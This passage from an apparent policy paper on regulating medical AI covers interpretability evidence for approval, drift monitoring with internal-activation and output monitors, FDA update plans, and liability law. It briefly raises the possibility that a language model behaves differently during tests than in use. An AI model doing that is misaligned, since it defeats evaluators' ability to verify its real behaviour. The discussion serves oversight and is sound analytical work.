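These uses need different amounts of proof. Weak evidence can justify another test, because a false alarm takes up some of the company's time and money. Narrowing the intended use needs more support, since it may deprive patients of a useful program. Extending the intended use needs the most, because it is the only one of the four in which internal evidence replaces outcome data, and a mistake would affect patients.

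The mirrored patients are a case where an extension might be reasonable. About one person in 10,000 has this anatomy, so a company would struggle to find 300 of them with a collapsed lung. If it found ten and the program caught all ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent. But if experiments showed that the same internal features caused the flags in these ten patients as in everyone else, and that disabling those features had the same effect, the reviewer would have some reason to expect the main test results to apply to them. The company should still disclose how few such patients it tested and collect results after clearance, much as FDA expects under its plausible mechanism framework for individualized drugs.

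This procedure gives internal evidence less weight than Kästner and Crook would like, but more than London's argument allows. It also fits Konrad and colleagues' concession. If a language model might behave differently during tests, outcome data cannot establish how it behaves in use, and the reviewer would have to rely more on evidence about its internals.

### What it would cost

Companies will prefer explanations that make their products look good. In the worked example, a program with a shortcut passes the internal check 40 percent of the time. If its maker can try three checks that err independently and report only a favorable one, the program will pass at least one 78 percent of the time. Almost every sound program would also pass at least one, so a reported pass would lower the chance of a shortcut only from 20 to about 16 percent. With five checks, the chance of a shortcut would still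 be almost 19 percent after a reported pass, so the reviewer would learn almost nothing. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the check itself or by requiring companies to register their checks beforehand and report every result.

Trade secrets are a separate obstacle, because a company may refuse to hand over its model's weights if a competitor could use them to copy the product. An independent laboratory could run the experiment on the company's premises and send only the results to the regulator. Konrad and colleagues propose publishing evaluation methods and scoring rules while keeping sensitive tests and private data confidential. Keeping the test images secret would also make it harder for a company to train its program to pass the test.

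Reviewers would need new skills to judge these experiments. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that mechanistic research takes a lot of technical knowledge, money and time, and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They hope that findings about one system will apply to others with a similar design, which would spread the expense and effort. That is plausible for products built on the same foundation model, but a reviewer would still have to confirm each finding in the finished product. Reviewers can limit the number of such reviews by first asking whether outcome data can settle a claim.

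Rudin's policy is harder to justify if readable models are less accurate. Rudin argues that they don't have to be, and the argument is strongest for records with a modest number of meaningful facts, such as age and blood pressure, and weaker for images. According to Grote, the readable mammogram model by Barnett, Rudin and colleagues had an AUROC about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91, and it was unclear how an unconstrained network would have done on the same task. Grote also describes BagNets, networks that classify small patches of an image separately and combine the results in a way people can follow. They came close to the best opaque models on a standard set of everyday photographs. Grote would accept some loss of accuracy to get performance that is stable across hospitals.

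The worked example shows when that exchange is worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a readable program catches 87 percent of untreated collapsed lungs. A sound opaque program catches 90 percent, and an opaque program with a shortcut catches 60 percent. If *p* is the chance that the opaque program has a shortcut, its expected sensitivity is 90 − 30*p* percent, which equals 87 when *p* is 10 percent. Before any test, *p* is 20 percent and the readable program is the better choice. After the opaque program passes the internal check alone, the two are almost equal. After it passes the three-site test, its expected sensitivity is 88.8 percent, making it the better choice. The comparison assumes that the readable program has no shortcut, which its maker would also have to test.

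## Using internal evidence to monitor a model after approval

If a regulator approves a program for patients on whom it has barely been tested, such as those with mirrored organs, it depends on someone noticing if the program later fails. Well-tested programs can also fail after approval. Suppose the drain-reading program detects 98 percent of collapsed lungs that have a chest drain and 60 percent of those that don't. If doctors begin treating more small collapsed lungs without a drain, and the share of cases with one falls from 80 to 50 percent, the program's sensitivity would fall from 90.4 to 79 percent (0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 60), although nobody had altered the program. This is distribution drift, a change over time in patients, equipment or practice that makes a model's inputs differ from those in its tests.

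### Why failures are hard to see

To measure a program's accuracy, a hospital has to know which patients had the disease. A radiologist reads every X-ray that a triage program sorts, so the hospital finds out fairly soon, but someone still has to compare thousands of reports with the program's results. In breast screening, a missed cancer may take two years to appear, and the clinic that missed it may never hear about it.

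Treatment also changes the outcomes. If a program warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors give antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop it. The warning will then look like a false alarm, so a useful program can look inaccurate. A program can also look better than it is, because doctors order more tests for the patients it flags and are less likely to find disease in the patients it misses.

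### How little monitoring is on record

On monitoring, Konrad and colleagues cite a review by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). It examined FDA's public documents for AI devices authorized between 1995 and 2023 and found that 62 of them, or 9.0 percent, contained a prospective study for surveillance after sale. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives 9 percent as the share of tools with a surveillance plan. That goes further than the evidence, since a company may have a plan that its public summary omits. The paper's description of current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive is still plausible.

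*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices until August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8 percent), at a median of 458 days after authorization. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no problem reports in FDA's adverse event database and no safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Many of the recalls may have been unrelated to a model's accuracy, because 29 involved products that combine software with hardware.

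*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that AI devices had lower rates of recalls and reported adverse events than other devices cleared through the 510(k) route. That could mean they are safer, or that their failures go unreported. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* supports the second explanation, finding that reports in FDA's database were often incomplete or inaccurate and did not cover the main risks of AI, such as unrepresentative training data. A radiologist who finds a collapsed lung late in the ordinary queue may not think of the delay as a device failure.

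### What a hospital can watch without diagnoses

A monitoring team that lacks diagnoses can still compare this month's data with data from when the program worked well:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Image brightness, type of machine, patients' ages | Many changes do not affect accuracy |
| Outputs | Share of X-rays flagged, average score | A change may reflect the patients rather than the program |
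| Internal activations | Average activity of a layer or of one feature | The activity can change without affecting the output |
| Explanations | Facts or image areas that a method ranks highest | The explanation may not be faithful |

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which factories use to monitor production. A team plots a measure over time and investigates when it crosses a preset limit. Tighter limits catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will raise two or three false alarms a year, and a team running 20 such tests can expect about one a week. Investigating an alarm may require the developer, clinicians, IT staff and a statistician.

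Internal activity could make some alarms easier to interpret. In the example of changing treatment, the program would correctly flag about 13 percent fewer X-rays. From the outputs alone, the hospital could not tell whether fewer patients had collapsed lungs or the program was missing more cases. The drain feature would be active in 62 percent of correct flags, down from 87 percent, which would point to the cause. However, the hospital could get the same warning by counting drains in radiologists' reports, and a maker that knew about the feature should have fixed the program before selling it. Internal monitoring is more useful when the maker cannot remove a dependency or when its importance is still unclear.

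### Whether internal signals give better warning

Some early results were encouraging. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a 2020 method for tissue images that averages each filter's activity over an image, then measures how far these averages differ between old and new data. Larger differences were associated with worse performance, although the strength of this association varied with the layer, model and data. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) reports that a score computed without diagnoses tracked performance closely when researchers introduced artificial drift. Neither result shows that a hospital would learn more from these measures than from the model's ordinary outputs.

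*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared several detectors on 130,486 retinal images. The study's model for diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity between 50 and 79 percent depending on patients' ethnicity, so a change in who attended a clinic could greatly change its overall sensitivity. The original data already included every group, so no single image would look unusual after such a change. The detectors therefore compared whole batches of images.

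One detector used the eye model's outputs and needed no training. Another was a separate network trained to distinguish old images from new ones. When the new batch came only from patients with other illnesses, both detected the change every time in batches of 100 images. But the separate network also needed 500 new images for training. At a clinic that takes 50 images a day, the first detector would need two days of data and the second would need 12 days.

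The separate network was better at detecting subtle changes. The output test missed a switch to only Latin American patients, who were already the largest group in the original data, but the network detected it reliably. The network was also the only detector to pick up a change in patients' sex, though it did so just 79 percent of the time with 30,000 training images, which the same clinic would need 600 days to collect.

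Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of internal activity with outputs in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast, and ran them through two public classifiers. A monitor of internal activity raised an alarm in 97 percent of tests, compared with 52 percent for a monitor of the classifiers' output scores.

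The internal monitor looks much more sensitive, but the team also tested whether its alarms meant anything. A classifier's last step turns internal activity *h* into scores *z* by a weighted sum:

*z* = *Wh* + *c*

Internal activity can change without changing the score. Suppose there are two internal units, and the score is twice the activity of unit A minus the activity of unit B. Activities of 3 and 1 give a score of 5, and so do activities of 4 and 3. These classifiers had 1,024 internal units at this step, and the team studied five scores, so activity could vary in 1,019 independent directions without changing any of the scores.

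Badea and colleagues used this fact to design six alterations that changed the internal activity but left every output the same, apart from rounding error. The internal monitor raised an alarm for all six, and the output monitor raised none. A hospital using the internal monitor would have investigated six changes that could not have affected a patient.

The team then tried to predict how much each image change would worsen the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and the truth. The best predictor was the average shift in the output probabilities. Neither internal measure did significantly better than assuming that every change caused the average amount of harm. However, an internal measure ranked best at predicting the loss of AUROC, so whether internal measures are useful depends partly on which kind of harm a hospital cares about.

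The study is good evidence that an internal alarm needs its own validation, but weaker evidence about how the monitors would compare in a hospital. The image changes were artificial, and neither classifier reached the minimum accuracy the team had set. The study also compared separate batches rather than following a program over time, so it did not test which monitor would warn earliest.

Monitoring outputs can also miss changes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which studied chest X-rays from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, found that tracking performance alone was a poor way to detect drift. A hospital might want to know that patients with a new disease have arrived even if average accuracy looks stable. Combining signals may work best. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) combines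 outputs with image features learned without diagnoses to tell whether the images have changed, the disease has become more or less common, or both.

### A probe as an alarm

A probe could also watch individual cases. Basu and colleagues' probe separated hazardous from harmless patient cases far better than the language model's own answers did, so a hospital might run such a probe beside the model and send suspicious cases to a clinician. As with flags for collapsed lungs, the share of alarms that are true depends on how common hazards are. If *p* is the share of hazardous cases, then:

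share of alarms that are true = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Suppose a probe has 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, the hospital handles 1,000 messages a day, and a clinician needs five minutes to check each alarm. In Basu and colleagues' data, 6 percent of the real patient messages were hazardous. The table compares that rate with a rate of 1 percent:

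| | 6% hazardous | 1% hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous messages | 60 | 10 |
| True alarms | 54 | 9 |
| False alarms | 47 | About 50 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 53% | 15% |
| Daily checking time | 8.4 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Checking time per hazard found | 9 minutes | 33 minutes |

At the higher hazard rate, checking alarms takes about 59 hours a week, or the work of one and a half full-time clinicians. At the lower rate it takes 34 hours. Hazards fall by five-sixths but checking time falls by less than half, because most of it is now spent on false alarms. A clinician who sees five or six false alarms for every true one may start dismissing them. For half the alarms to be true at the lower rate, the probe would need a specificity of about 99.1 percent without losing sensitivity.

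A maker's test results could easily hide a high share of false alarms if hazards are more common in the test than in the hospital. Hazards made up 36 percent of the cases in Basu and colleagues' study, and at that rate 91 percent of the probe's alarms would be true. A hospital should therefore ask how many alarms to expect at its own rate of hazards.

The probe needs monitoring too, because its accuracy can drift along with the model's. Missed hazards are harder to count than false alarms, because at the 1 percent rate a clinician would have to read about 940 messages that raised no alarm to find one hazard the probe had missed. Before paying for any of this, a hospital should check that the probe does better than a simple search for words such as "overdose".

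Large hospitals could manage this work more easily than small ones. The American Hospital Association has told FDA that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", according to the trade magazine 24x7. It also wants lower-risk tools to be exempt from monitoring requirements. The ethicist Kellie Owens told MedTech Dive that academic medical centers scrutinize their AI tools closely, but that it is often unclear who must make sure the tools keep performing well. Owens says this is the vendors' responsibility, but that they do not always fulfill it.

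### Explanation checks in NHS safety files

England's National Health Service (NHS) already requires safety files for health software. The DCB0129 standard applies to makers, and DCB0160 applies to the organizations that use their products. Both standards require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how to control it, and a clinical safety case, which explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither defines what evidence should be provided about an AI product's reasoning or drift.

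In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) proposes adding explanations to these files at five points: when identifying hazards, validating the model, evaluating it with clinicians, justifying the remaining risk, and monitoring it in use. During monitoring, the maker would track which facts or image areas an explanation method ranks as important, and a marked change would prompt a review or retraining. This approach is practical because safety officers would use documents they already keep.

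The evidence for the framework is one simulated example. In it, a sepsis model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to breathing rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients. The team logged this as a hazard and retrained the model, and the weights became more balanced. Because the example is simulated, it cannot show that the checks would find real faults or protect patients. Gigiu acknowledges that nobody has tried the framework in a working NHS service, and suggests a pilot in the MHRA's AI Airlock, starting with lower-risk tools.

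Gigiu also accepts that explanations can be unstable and should only supplement other tests. This instability is a serious limitation when a maker updates a model. Arun and colleagues found that heat maps often changed a lot when they retrained a network from a different random start, so an alarm after an update might mean little. Between updates, the model stays the same, so a change in its explanations is more likely to reflect a change in the patients or data. A pilot could test whether such changes warn of errors sooner than a simple count of flags.

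### Updates and change control plans

A maker may need a new FDA submission if it changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker make changes that FDA has authorized in advance without a new submission. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that detects pneumothorax might plan to retrain it on images from a new X-ray machine and release the update only if sensitivity stays above a stated level.

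The FDA proposed a framework for such updates in 2019 and issued final guidance on the plans in 2024, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Few makers used them at first. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found plans in the summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 (16.7 percent). Plans were less common for radiology devices (15 of 125) than for other devices (13 of 43).

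In principle, a plan could let the maker repeat only part of its testing if experiments showed that an update had left the relevant mechanism unchanged. FDA's draft framework for gene editing already lets evidence about one version of a treatment support the next. For software, the maker would have to show that it had found the same mechanism in both versions, which is difficult because retraining can rearrange a network's features. It would also have to show that this mechanism accounts for nearly all of the program's diagnostic behavior, including in rare groups. Changes outside the network, such as a new threshold or a new way of resizing images, would need separate checks.

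The maker would then need a record showing that accuracy held after past updates that left the mechanism unchanged. Even if accuracy held after each of 30 such updates, up to 9.5 percent of similar updates could still reduce it, by the same calculation used for missed diagnoses. Few companies have made 30 comparable updates.

Running the old and updated versions of a model on stored images, as Larsen and colleagues did with Transpara, takes few resources and directly shows which patients' results change. Comparing the versions' internal features is therefore unlikely to replace this test soon, but it could help decide which images to include. For example, if an update strengthened a feature that responds to pacemakers, the maker should add images from more patients with pacemakers to the test.

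Products built on another company's language model pose a further problem because that company may update the model without involving the device maker. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA has asked how makers should detect such changes. Options for controlling changes range from recording them in the maker's quality system to getting FDA's authorization first. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes. Device makers usually cannot see the model's internal activity, but this test requires only the model's answers.

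### Accepting less evidence before sale

In its August 2026 paper on generative AI, FDA asked whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring. The maker might repeat its benchmark tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift. FDA also asked whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

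Innolitics strongly supports shifting the burden of evidence from before sale to after it, which it says would save companies money and give FDA more evidence. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one population, and that a company must pay for it before earning any revenue. It also argues that monitoring can catch failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper clearances, but its point about unpredictable failures is sound. According to Medical Device Network, FDA has noted that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions.

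The main argument against the trade is that patients bear the risk until someone detects a fault. The drain-reading program is not generative AI, but it shows how long detection can take. Suppose a hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day, 2 percent show a collapsed lung, and one in five of those patients has no drain. If clinicians review a random 5 percent of the X-rays, they will need 1,900 days, or more than five years, to see 38 untreated cases. Fifty hospitals that pooled their reviews would need only 38 days, but in that time the program would leave about 300 untreated collapsed lungs in the ordinary queue. The company could have found 38 such cases in an archive before selling the program.

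The trade is therefore much easier to defend for failures that no reasonable test could have covered, such as an unusual phrase in a patient's message, than for known risks that a company can test cheaply. The trade also requires monitoring that works, and a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates. Researchers have not shown that internal alarms reliably detect harm in use, so the alarms do not yet make the trade safer.

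FDA may not have the legal power to carry out the trade. Its paper left that question open, and Lenz thinks the proposals for monitoring may require new powers. FDA can already order surveillance of certain devices whose failure could seriously harm patients, usually for up to three years, and it can make surveillance one of the special controls for a device type. But a language model can change for as long as it is on the market. Lenz also notes that FDA's quality rules require a maker to repeat its checks when it changes a design, whereas a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change.

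Lenz adds that FDA's guidance on benefits and risks already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to use that option. If it used the option for generative AI, makers of other devices could ask for the same treatment.

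## Using internal evidence to decide who is liable for harm

A fault that neither testing nor monitoring catches may be discovered only when a patient sues. Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain from a collapsed lung. The program that screens his X-ray relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, and he has no drain, so it marks the X-ray "routine". A radiologist reads it four hours later and sees the collapse at once, but by then the trapped air has stopped the man's heart, and lack of oxygen has damaged his brain. He could sue the clinicians, the hospital or the program's maker.

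### What the patient has to prove

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes a malpractice framework shared by the United States and Germany. The patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides between experts hired by the two sides. In Germany, the court appoints an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter. A claim against the AI's maker depends instead on a defect in the product.

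| Defendant | What the patient must prove in the United States | Where opacity gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | A reasonably careful clinician would have acted differently and prevented the harm | A clinician who could not see the fault is hard to call careless |
| Hospital | An employee was careless, or the hospital chose, checked or maintained the program carelessly | The hospital can say it had no means of looking inside |
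| Maker | The program had a defect, and the defect caused the harm | The patient cannot tell why the program missed his X-ray |

The radiologist has a good defense because they read the X-rays in the order the hospital intended and missed nothing. The emergency doctor is more exposed to liability if a careful colleague would have suspected a collapsed lung from examining the patient and called radiology. Professional custom normally sets the standard of care, but Sreekumar and Horton note in *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare* that courts in a minority of US jurisdictions can find a doctor negligent for following custom if a reasonably prudent doctor would have acted differently.

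The hospital's excuse is weaker. It could not inspect the network, but it could have run the program on its own archived X-rays and compared the results for patients with and without drains.

The patient must also prove that the delay caused the brain damage. If 10 in 100 such patients suffer brain damage when treated promptly, and 15 in 100 when treated four hours late, the delay accounts for five of the 15 injuries, so the chance that it caused this patient's injury is one in three. A court that requires the delay to be more likely than not the cause would reject the claim. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) reports that France, Italy and many US states allow compensation for a "loss of chance", which could give him part of his damages. No experiment on the program can help prove that the delay caused the injury, because that depends on the course of the disease.

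*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, finds that an AI program's opacity makes it harder to determine what caused a clinical error and whether the doctor or the developer was negligent. Wei and colleagues argue that patients may therefore sue the doctor or hospital even when the program was at fault, because that claim is easier to prove. They cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 European countries between 2000 and 2016.

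### The claim against the maker

US product liability law recognizes manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. A shortcut is best described as a design defect, because every copy of the program has it. But Sreekumar and Horton explain that courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product, partly because it is intangible and often replaces something a person used to do. That reluctance may be fading. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead.

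Judges have decided few cases about injuries from medical AI. When Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University studied the subject in 2024, they had to rely largely on decisions about older kinds of software. More suits may follow, since the first lawsuits over new imaging technologies have tended to come sooner with each generation. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports figures that Leonard Berlin collected in Cook County, Illinois. The first suit over ultrasound came more than 10 years after its introduction, compared with eight years for CT and four years for MRI.

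In many states, a patient who alleges a design defect must show that the maker could have used a reasonable, safer alternative design. Here the alternative would be the same network retrained on more X-rays of untreated patients. If the retrained version detects 90 percent of untreated collapsed lungs and the version on sale detects 60 percent, the patient has strong evidence of a defect without knowing how either version works.

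The same figures help to prove that the defect caused the program to miss this patient's collapsed lung. Of every 100 untreated collapsed lungs, the version on sale misses 40 and the retrained one misses 10. Even if all 10 are among the 40, the retrained version would have caught the other 30, so the chance that it would have caught his is at least 75 percent. If the version on sale had missed only 15 of every 100, the retrained version might have caught only five of those, and the figures alone would show only that the chance was at least one in three.

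Some courts distrust this kind of statistical proof, but the parties can also run the retrained version on the patient's own X-ray. They can do this only if the hospital and maker kept the original image, the exact version of the program and its threshold.

### Federal approval as a shield

Federal law bars states from imposing device requirements that differ from FDA's or add to them. This bar, called preemption, can block lawsuits as well as state statutes. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case over a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery, the Supreme Court held that preemption blocks most claims about the safety of a device with premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case over a failed pacemaker, the Court allowed claims against a device cleared through the 510(k) route, because that review had established similarity to an existing device rather than safety.

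*Lohr* is the more important case for AI because 96 percent of the AI devices that FDA has authorized came through 510(k), according to *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026). But some of their makers may still have a defense. Sreekumar and Horton point out that some courts have found special controls specific enough to block claims that would add to them. In 2024, a federal court in Louisiana applied similar reasoning to a glucose monitor that came through the De Novo route. Triage software for X-rays has special controls too, so the maker of the drain-reading program could make the same argument.

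Even when preemption applies, a patient can bring a "parallel" claim that the maker broke a state-law duty that matches a federal one. If the maker never separated patients with drains from those without, the patient could argue that it broke the special controls' requirement to test each important group. The claim would still have to rest on an existing state-law duty, and states differ on which duties they recognize.

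Sreekumar and Horton read preemption as covering any aspect of a device that FDA examined in setting or applying device-specific requirements, which is broader than *Lohr* requires. Under this reading, if FDA reviewed an experiment on the drain feature and found the result acceptable, the maker could argue that a jury may not reconsider the matter. If FDA accepted the mechanistic evidence too readily, an injured patient could then be worse off than if nobody had submitted it.

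### What an experiment on the network could prove

Outcome figures can show that a program fails untreated patients, but not why. An expert for the patient could digitally add a drain to his X-ray and check whether the program then marks it "critical". The expert could also insert into the program the internal activity that a drain normally produces. If both changes raise the score above the threshold, and matched controls barely change it, the missing drain probably explains the result for this X-ray. This finding is more specific than an average effect measured across many patients.

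The finding would help most if the maker blamed the harm on something else, such as a blurred image or an unusual patient. It would not prove that a safer design was available, and it is less direct evidence than a test of the retrained version.

Internal evidence from the maker's own files could be more damaging. A report written before the sale that identified the drain feature would show that the maker knew of the risk and failed to warn hospitals. In many states, a patient who proves conscious disregard of a danger can also seek punitive damages. Without such a report, a jury could still find that any competent maker of pneumothorax software should have checked for this shortcut, because researchers described it in 2019.

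### Whether a judge would admit it

In US federal courts, expert evidence must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side offering it must show that it is more likely than not based on sufficient facts, produced by reliable methods and reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that judges can ask about a method. Most states use a similar test, although some ask mainly whether experts generally accept the method. The drain experiment would get mixed answers:

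| Question from *Daubert* | How the experiment would do |
|---|---|
| Can others test the claim? | Well, if the other side's expert can use the same program and X-rays |
| Have the methods passed peer review? | Partly, but mostly in work on research models |
| Is the error rate known? | Poorly, because few studies measure how often such methods accuse a sound program |
| Do standards control how experts apply it? | Poorly, because analysts can defend different choices |
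| Do experts generally accept it? | For research, but not yet for assigning blame |

A judge can admit a method that does badly on some of these questions. Much would depend on whether the expert had used matched controls and predicted the result in advance. Digitally adding a drain to an X-ray would be easier to defend than manipulating the model's internal activity, because the expert could repeat the test on hundreds of other X-rays and report how often it misleads. An expert who relied on a language model to name the internal feature would also be challenged on whether the name was right.

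A separate proposal, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. For example, it would apply if the patient's lawyer ran a second AI program on the X-ray and presented its answer as proof that the collapse was visible. It would not normally cover the drain experiment, which an expert would present, or the original "routine" mark if a party used it only to show what the program had done.

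The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) considered public comments in May, rewrote the rule and decided not to seek comments on the new version yet. Its parent committee sent the rule back for further study in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

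The draft still suggests how judges might treat opacity. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules wrote in its explanatory note that if nobody can explain how an AI process reached a result, a court should usually find that the process's reliability has not been established. But an expert could overcome this by explaining how developers trained the system and presenting validation studies showing a low error rate. The committee treats outcome validation as an acceptable substitute for an explanation, much as FDA does. It would also have judges consider whether the opposing side and independent evaluators had access to the system.

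### Europe's new rules on proof

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software and does not require patients to prove that the maker was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Programs sold before then stay under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software. It is less certain when an updated version of an older program counts as a new product.

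The patient must still show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Wei and colleagues warn that a court might treat a missed lesion as poor performance rather than a lack of safety. That is a real risk for some diagnostic software. But for a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage, the directive requires courts to consider any failure to fulfill that purpose. A program that exists to get urgent X-rays read sooner fits this description well.

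A patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. The order covers evidence at the maker's disposal, which would include test results and any internal analysis it had already done. The order probably would not require the maker to run a new experiment on the network.

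The directive also lets courts presume what the patient cannot prove:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose evidence as ordered | A defect | The maker withholds results for patients without drains |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The maker skipped a required test |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect | The program marks every X-ray "routine" for a day |
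| The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | A causal link | A program known to miss untreated patients misses this one |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | The patient would have to explain the network |

The last presumption addresses opacity. The directive's preamble gives an example of excessive difficulty, in which a patient could prove a causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The patient does not have to explain why the system's characteristics make proof hard, but must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Separate accuracy figures for patients without drains would be a good way to show this.

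The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. Mechanistic evidence may therefore be more useful to defendants than to patients in Europe. But a maker would struggle to prove from the network's internals that its program ignores drains. Strong results on untreated patients would be a better rebuttal.

These rules apply to claims against makers and certain other businesses in the supply chain. National law governs claims that a doctor or hospital was careless. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have added disclosure duties and a presumption of causation to fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

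### The right to an explanation under data-protection law

European patients may also be able to get information from a hospital before they sue. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check (C-203/22). The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much she can see.

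The words "actually applied" come closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in the AI Act's rules on interpretation. A plausible account of how such systems usually work would not meet that standard. The injured man might need only one sentence, stating that the program would have marked his X-ray "critical" if it had shown a drain. That sentence would also help make a claim against the maker plausible enough for a disclosure order.

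The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The hospital could argue that a radiologist made the diagnosis. The patient could reply that the program alone decided how long he waited, and that the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a computed score can itself be a decision if others rely on it heavily. It is unclear which side would win, and even if the patient did, the hospital might not know what the program had responded to.

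### How mock jurors assign blame

Suppose instead that the radiologist had read the X-ray promptly and also missed the collapse. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on such errors, led by Michael Bernstein. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, over a missed brain bleed and a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned its error rates. The results for the brain bleed were:

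| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and a known share of its negative results are wrong | One-third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Participants clearly judged the radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with a correct AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI helped the radiologist little, and the difference between 56 and 50 percent could be due to chance. Telling participants about error rates made them more lenient, so ordinary validation data can affect blame without any explanation of how the AI works.

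In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result, 74.7 percent sided with the patient. When the radiologist first read it without AI and then again with it, 52.9 percent did. Both scenarios described the same final error and injury, so participants were judging how carefully the radiologist had worked.

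Experiments on treatment advice also suggest that following AI offers some protection. In Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation before a patient came to harm. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study with 1,202 US adults and extended it to Germany. In their scenario, an AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7:

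| AI recommendation and doctor's response | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
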